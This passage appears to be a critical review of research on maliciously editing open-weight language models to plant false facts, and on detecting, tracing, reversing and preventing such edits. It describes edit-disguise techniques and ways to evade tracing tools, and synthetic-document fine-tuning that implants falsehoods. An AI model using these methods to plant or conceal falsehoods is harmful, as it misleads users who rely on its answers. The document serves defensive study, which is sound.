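Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious edits are highly effective and hard to detect. Their first-row scores may be inflated in the way the Mirage study describes. WISE scored 100% on their Llama 3 model, but at most 21% in the realistic tests on Llama-3-8b. The evidence that the edits are hard to detect is also mixed. Five misinformation edits with ROME lowered scores on four general benchmarks by at most 1.3 percentage points, but ROME changed roughly half or more of the unrelated answers in the table. The benchmark figures for ROME's bias edits are identical to those Chen and colleagues had published,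 so they don't independently confirm that result.

The group also briefly tested two remedies. A classifier trained on GPT-2 XL's outputs and internal states recognised ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but did not generalise well to editing methods it had not been trained on. Special prompts partly reversed in-context edits, but the results were unstable. Changes to the weights were hard to undo without the original model.

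### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many newer models use a different design, called mixture-of-experts. In these models, each feed-forward layer consists of many separate modules, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. An edit to one layer can change which experts the later routers select, which disturbs answers unrelated to the edit.

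*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that limits this disturbance. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, scored 99.3% on efficacy and 94.1% on generalization. GPT-OSS-20B scored 95.9% on efficacy but only 44.1% on generalization. These scores come from the usual lenient tests. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) adapts MEMIT to mixture-of-experts models and makes editing up to six times faster than comparable methods do. The switch to this design has therefore delayed editing more than prevented it.

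Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may be harder to attack. *CRANE* (2026) reports that existing editing methods fail on reasoning models that also process images. When a planted fact contradicted the picture, the model could reject the fact in its reasoning even though the edit was correctly stored. This protection depends on contrary evidence in the input, which a text question about an obscure fact does not provide.

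### How many people use open-weight models

The second objection is that most users rely on proprietary models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers control the training, and outsiders cannot download the weights or replace them with an edited version, so a malicious edit on a model hub would not reach most people who use AI.

Youssef and colleagues accept that most users rely on proprietary models, but argue that the journalists and privacy-minded organizations who run open-weight models themselves might pass on false output without checking it. This makes the likely harm smaller but not trivial. Still, a newsroom would have to choose the tampered copy over the original developer's, and the paper includes no evidence on how often people do that.

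They also point out that employees with access to a proprietary model's weights could edit it. Such an edit could reach far more people than an edited model shared on a hub. But it would be a failure of the company's internal security, and checks on hubs wouldn't stop it. The edit would also have to survive any further training by the company.

### Whether editing adds a new risk

Unedited models already show bias, produce misinformation and may contain backdoors. The third objection is that editing only amplifies these risks, which users should guard against anyway. The paper replies that edits can be more targeted and more severe, and that many tests for bias and misinformation look for systematic patterns, which an edited model may not show. This is a good answer to the objection as the paper words it, since general tests can easily miss a single planted falsehood.

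This answer is much weaker when editing is compared with other kinds of tampering. Training can also target a single statement, as in Chen and colleagues' single-layer tuning, and it is now clearly better for large numbers of facts. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B and scored them under realistic conditions. Their fine-tuning method succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 94.3% for AlphaEdit and 71.9% for MEMIT. It left general ability almost unchanged, whereas MEMIT reduced the general-ability score from 57.3 to 19.3. It was also more than 20 times as fast per edit as either.

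The best answer to the first objection, that mass editing wrecks models, is now that one method doesn't wreck them. But that method is fine-tuning, so this answer strengthens the third objection.

Fine-tuning can also plant falsehoods more deeply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most editing studies use. They compared AlphaEdit, persuasive prompts and synthetic document fine-tuning. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false claim as true, and the target model trains on them. They used 40,000 of these documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

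One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking for the temperature, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the models that their training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models trained on the documents usually used the false claim in these tasks and defended it when challenged. Prompted models used it too, but often gave it up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Even training on the documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity.

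The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the group wanted to plant detailed stories and had to split each one into many single-sentence edits. An attacker who wants the model to give one wrong answer doesn't need that much detail. Still, like the weak multi-step scores in EditRisk-Bench, the result indicates that editing changes a model's answers more readily than its inferences.

Prompts alone are also poor at making a falsehood look like the model's own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a marked part of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. On simple questions, the original model acted on the false fact without naming the prompt as its source only 9% of the time. When it went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned the source. Training on documents about 10,000 other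 facts raised the 9% rate to 86%, though the resulting beliefs held up less well when challenged than beliefs planted by training on a single fact.

Editing takes far less effort than synthetic document fine-tuning, but an attacker blocked from editing could switch to fine-tuning and often get a better result.

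## Whether malicious edits can be detected, undone or prevented

When Youssef and colleagues wrote the position paper, the two main defences against malicious edits were narrow. A classifier could flag an edited fact, but only if someone asked about that fact. Specially tuned tokens could cancel in-context edits, which don't change the model file. The authors called for tools that find edits in the weights, ways to reverse them, models that resist unauthorised editing, and checks on what uploaders say about their models. Researchers have since made good progress on the first two and much less on the others.

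### Flagging an edited fact

The classifier comes from *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), by four of the position paper's five authors. Editing tends to make models unusually confident about the edited facts, and the classifier relies on this. For each fact, the researchers asked a model a question and recorded the last layer's vector for the question's final token, along with the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers, using only 126 examples, half of them edited.

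They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of edits caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, F1 was 91–98% for ROME and 74–89% for MEMIT. F1 was lower for two methods that use a helper network, at 54–81% for MEND and 62–76% for MALMEN, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model won't have a list of its edits to train the classifier on, but they can make their own edits to the base model and train the classifier on those. With ROME edits, a classifier trained this way on GPT-2 XL scored 95% on a fine-tuned version, nearly as high as on the original.

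The classifier still needs a list of facts to test, and the group assumed that the defender knows which editing method the attacker used. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in these tests, where about half the facts were edited. In the best case, 98.6% of alarms were correct and the classifier caught 97.4% of edits, which implies a false alarm for roughly 1.4% of unedited facts. Someone who checked 10,000 facts to find one malicious edit would get about 140 false alarms.

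### Reading the planted answer from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao et al., 2025) removed the need for a list of suspect facts. The paper is by the same four authors and appeared at ICLR in 2026. Its tool, EditScope, learns to recover the planted answer from the edited matrix alone, without the original matrix or any question about the fact.

1. Make hundreds of single edits to a model, each starting from the original. Keep each edited matrix together with the answer it plants, such as "Rome".
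2. Replace the question with five meaningless tokens, the same ones every time, so that the input can't give away the answer.
3. Put an edited matrix into the model, run the model on those tokens, and adjust the other weights in the same layer to make the planted answer more likely. Repeat this over all the training matrices.
4. Put in a matrix with an unknown edit and read the model's output.

The group trained EditScope on 600 matrices covering 20 relations, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters. EditScope named the planted answer 88–99% of the time across four models on new edits made with ROME or an improved version of it. Accuracy stayed above 85% on 11 relations not in the training data. The group thinks this works because the edit makes the planted answer far more prominent in the matrix than ordinary facts.

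However, someone who knows that "Rome" was planted still doesn't know that the edit concerns the Eiffel Tower. A separate classifier predicts the edit's relation from the matrix. With 30 possible relations, it was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL but only 27% on Llama 3. Neither tool recovers the edit's subject.

### Removing the edit

The group's method for reversing edits uses singular values. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, each with a singular value that measures its size. Those with the largest singular values have the most influence on what the matrix does.

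ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the original, so a large enough edit should reappear as one of the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL the largest piece of the edited matrix was almost parallel to the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama 3 the edit was spread over several of the top pieces. To undo it, the group deleted the $k$ largest pieces and kept the rest:

$$\tilde{W} = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

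Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value, and the column $u_i$ times the row $v_i^\top$ gives the direction of that piece.

For example, a 3×3 matrix with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3, 2 and 1. An edit that adds 10 to the last diagonal entry raises it to 11, which becomes the largest singular value. Deleting the component with that singular value removes the edit, but also the original 1. If the edit had added only 1, the last entry would be 2, and deleting the largest component would remove the original 3 and leave the edit in place.

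Both problems occur in real models. The table gives the results for single edits as percentages, using the value of $k$ that restored the original answer most often.

| Method | Model | Planted answer identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 62.9 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 74.4 |
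| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 71.0 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 54.9 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 64 |

Reversal is better at removing the falsehood than at restoring the original answer. An answer counts as restored if the model's next token matches the original model's. After reversal, about 6% of ROME's planted answers survived on Llama 3, compared with 26% on Qwen2.5. Reversal didn't noticeably harm Llama 3 on six standard language tasks.

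The exact choice of $k$ matters little for ROME once it reaches about 10, but it matters a lot for other methods, so a defender who doesn't know which method was used could easily choose a bad value. Reversing MEND's edits to GPT-2 XL required $k=1$, and deleting three pieces instead of one cut the share of answers restored from 74% to 20%. Reversing AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 3 required $k=2162$, more than half of all the pieces in each edited matrix.

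These results, by the position paper's own authors, weaken its argument that edits are hard to detect because they change so few weights. An edit that benchmarks miss can be conspicuous in the weights because it is confined to a few matrices.

It is less settled how to tell whether a model has been edited at all. The group deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave to the same snippet of ordinary text. Edited matrices averaged 2.46 continuations on GPT-J and 1.84 on Llama 3, versus about 1.4 for unedited ones. A hub can't work out from these averages how often it would wrongly accuse an honest uploader.

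Nearly all the tracing tests used single edits, although the reversal method also worked, usually somewhat less well, on models with 1,000 edits. The group also didn't test models with more than 8 billion parameters, models fine-tuned after editing, or attackers who try to hide an edit. EditScope already fails on AlphaEdit edits that no one has tried to hide, so an attacker could avoid tracing by choosing a different published method. The drawback for the attacker is that ordinary fine-tuning removed AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's.

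### A shared weakness, and undoing only some edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that many different edits depend on. Using 3,000 false facts, they trained a single mask, which is a list of weights to switch off in the edited matrix. They then tested it on 1,700 other false facts. Switching off 4.5–15% of the matrix made three models prefer the original answer again for 68–82% of the new ROME and MEMIT edits.

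One mask works on many facts, which suggests that these methods suppress the old fact without erasing it. The group found that the edited layer produces an abnormally strong signal, which takes precedence over the original knowledge in later attention modules. This might also explain why planted facts have so little effect on multi-step reasoning.

Both kinds of reversal would also remove honest corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to undo chosen edits and keep the rest. Its method shrinks individual entries within the largest pieces of the matrix, whereas the earlier method deletes whole pieces. The researchers made 100 edits to a model and then tried to reverse 50 of them. With ROME edits from CounterFact on Llama 3, 76% of the facts they wanted to reverse matched the original model, and 84% of the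 other edits survived. Deleting whole pieces reversed 79% but kept only 31% of the other edits. The new method did much worse with MEMIT edits from zsRE, where both figures were just under 50%.

A simpler approach is to edit the chosen facts back, using as the target what the model outputs when its largest pieces are deleted. On CounterFact, this preserved more of the other edits than the new method did (91% in the Llama 3 example, with the same 76% reversed), but on zsRE it usually preserved fewer. Both methods require the defender to already know which facts to reverse. Jiang and colleagues rely on detection tools to identify them and didn't test what happens when those tools make mistakes.

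### Comparing the model with the original

A defender who also has the original weights can learn much more. Companies may use editing to delete personal data from a model, and *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the change in the weights can reveal what they deleted. The study was about privacy, but the same technique could identify what an attacker planted.

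It follows from ROME's formula. Let $\Delta$ be the change to the matrix. Multiplying it by $C$, the matrix that summarises existing keys, cancels the $C^{-1}$ in the formula:

$$\Delta C = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Every row of the result is a multiple of $k_*$, the key for the edited subject. The investigator computes the keys of many candidate subjects and checks which one matches the rows. For each likely subject, they then search a list of candidate prompts for the one where the edited model's probabilities are much more concentrated on one answer than the original model's were.

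After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, this method recovered 99% of the subjects in CounterFact. It ranked the correct prompt first about half the time and in the top 20 in 94% of cases. It also recovered 99% of the subjects edited with AlphaEdit, whose edits EditScope could hardly trace.

But to do this, the investigator needs the weights from before and after the edit, the editing method and its settings, and lists of candidates that include the right subject and prompt. They also need an estimate of $C$, though a hundred text samples are enough for MEMIT. If the uploader has also fine-tuned the model, the difference in weights will include the effects of that training. The main experiments did not cover this case.

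Sun and colleagues also showed that an editor can disguise the trace by making the change in the weights point towards unrelated subjects, which they proposed as a way to protect private data. With MEMIT, the average rank of the true subjects among the candidates fell from about 51, close to the best possible for 100 edits, to 394, while the edits still worked about 96% of the time. Stronger disguises damaged the model. They didn't test the disguise against EditScope, but attackers may not leave such clear traces once people start looking for them.

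### Models that resist editing

The position paper's most ambitious proposal is a "conditionally editable" model. It would be trained so that any edit ruins its general abilities unless the editor uses a private key, which the model's creator could keep or share with trusted developers. The paper acknowledges that this might be hard, and nobody seems to have built one. The most similar safeguards are "self-destructing" models, which *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) lists among the prominent defenses against harmful fine-tuning.

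Holmov and colleagues came closest to blocking edits directly. When they left their mask on during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They didn't test AlphaEdit. They suggest that developers could use the mask to lock a model, but I doubt this would protect a model that anyone can download. An attacker could restore the missing weights from an unlocked copy, or edit a different layer, since Hase and colleagues found that ROME works at almost every layer. Someone who wants to plant a single falsehood could also keep trying until an edit succeeds.

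Evidence on other kinds of tampering is discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models still refuse harmful requests after tampering. Five were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including one trained specifically to resist tampering. They tried nine attacks on each model, with 40 settings per attack, and counted only results where the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under at least one attack.

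They also cite a review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

TamperBench measures refusals, and its attacks don't include knowledge editing, so it doesn't directly test the position paper's proposal. Preventing false edits may be even harder, because a defence against harmful fine-tuning can at least be designed to detect harmful material, while a false statement about the Eiffel Tower looks just like a true one. Blocking every change would stop false edits, but it would also make a model useless to people who download open-weight models to adapt them.

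### Proving where a model came from

Hubs could instead help users check what they are downloading. The checks would have to be largely automatic, since Hugging Face hosted over 395,000 open-weight text-generation models in August 2026, according to *The Tokens Remember* (2026). What a check can achieve depends on what the uploader claims.

If an uploader claims to offer an exact copy of a known model, users can check the claim with a checksum, a short code computed from a file. Altering even one weight changes the code, so PoisonGPT would have failed this test against the real GPT-J. Users need a trustworthy source for the correct code, which digital signatures can provide. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a standard for signing models that lets users confirm who signed a model and that nobody has changed its files since. But a malicious publisher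 can validly sign a malicious model. Compressed or converted copies also fail a checksum test, even if nobody has tampered with them.

Checksums can't reveal a malicious edit in a model that someone claims to have fine-tuned, like the position paper's news summarizer, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original's. A signature would still identify the publisher, but it wouldn't show how the publisher changed the model. Hugging Face's scanners look mainly for malware and for files that could run hidden code, whereas planting a falsehood only slightly changes the values of the model's weights.

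The uploader would have to prove that the claimed training produced the uploaded weights. A third party could repeat the training if it had the data, code and settings, but hardware differences often prevent an exact match, and the resulting differences in the weights could mask a single edit. Secure hardware could record what training took place, and Mithril Security advertised AICert as roughly this kind of product. Cryptographic proofs could verify the training while keeping the data private, but they require a great deal of computation for models with billions of parameters.

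Even a perfect proof of training would not rule out a planted falsehood, because an attacker could put it in the training data. Someone would also have to inspect the data.

### The Edit Declaration Badge

The authors' last proposal is for hubs to invite publishers to declare how they modified a model, including the editing methods they used and the facts they changed. Publishers who made a full declaration would receive an "Edit Declaration Badge" and a prominent place in curated collections. The authors kept the scheme voluntary because they thought mandatory verification would be impractical.

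This would do little to stop a malicious uploader, who could declare some harmless changes and leave out the planted falsehood. If nobody checks the declarations, the badge would then make the tampered model look more trustworthy and bring it more users. An attacker could also declare nothing, and would not stand out as long as many honest publishers did the same.

The badge would be more useful if hubs checked declarations against the weights. If a publisher declared no edits but EditScope found a planted answer, the publisher would need to explain the discrepancy. Declarations could also help with selective reversal, because a defender who finds several edits in a model needs a way to tell the honest corrections from the rest.
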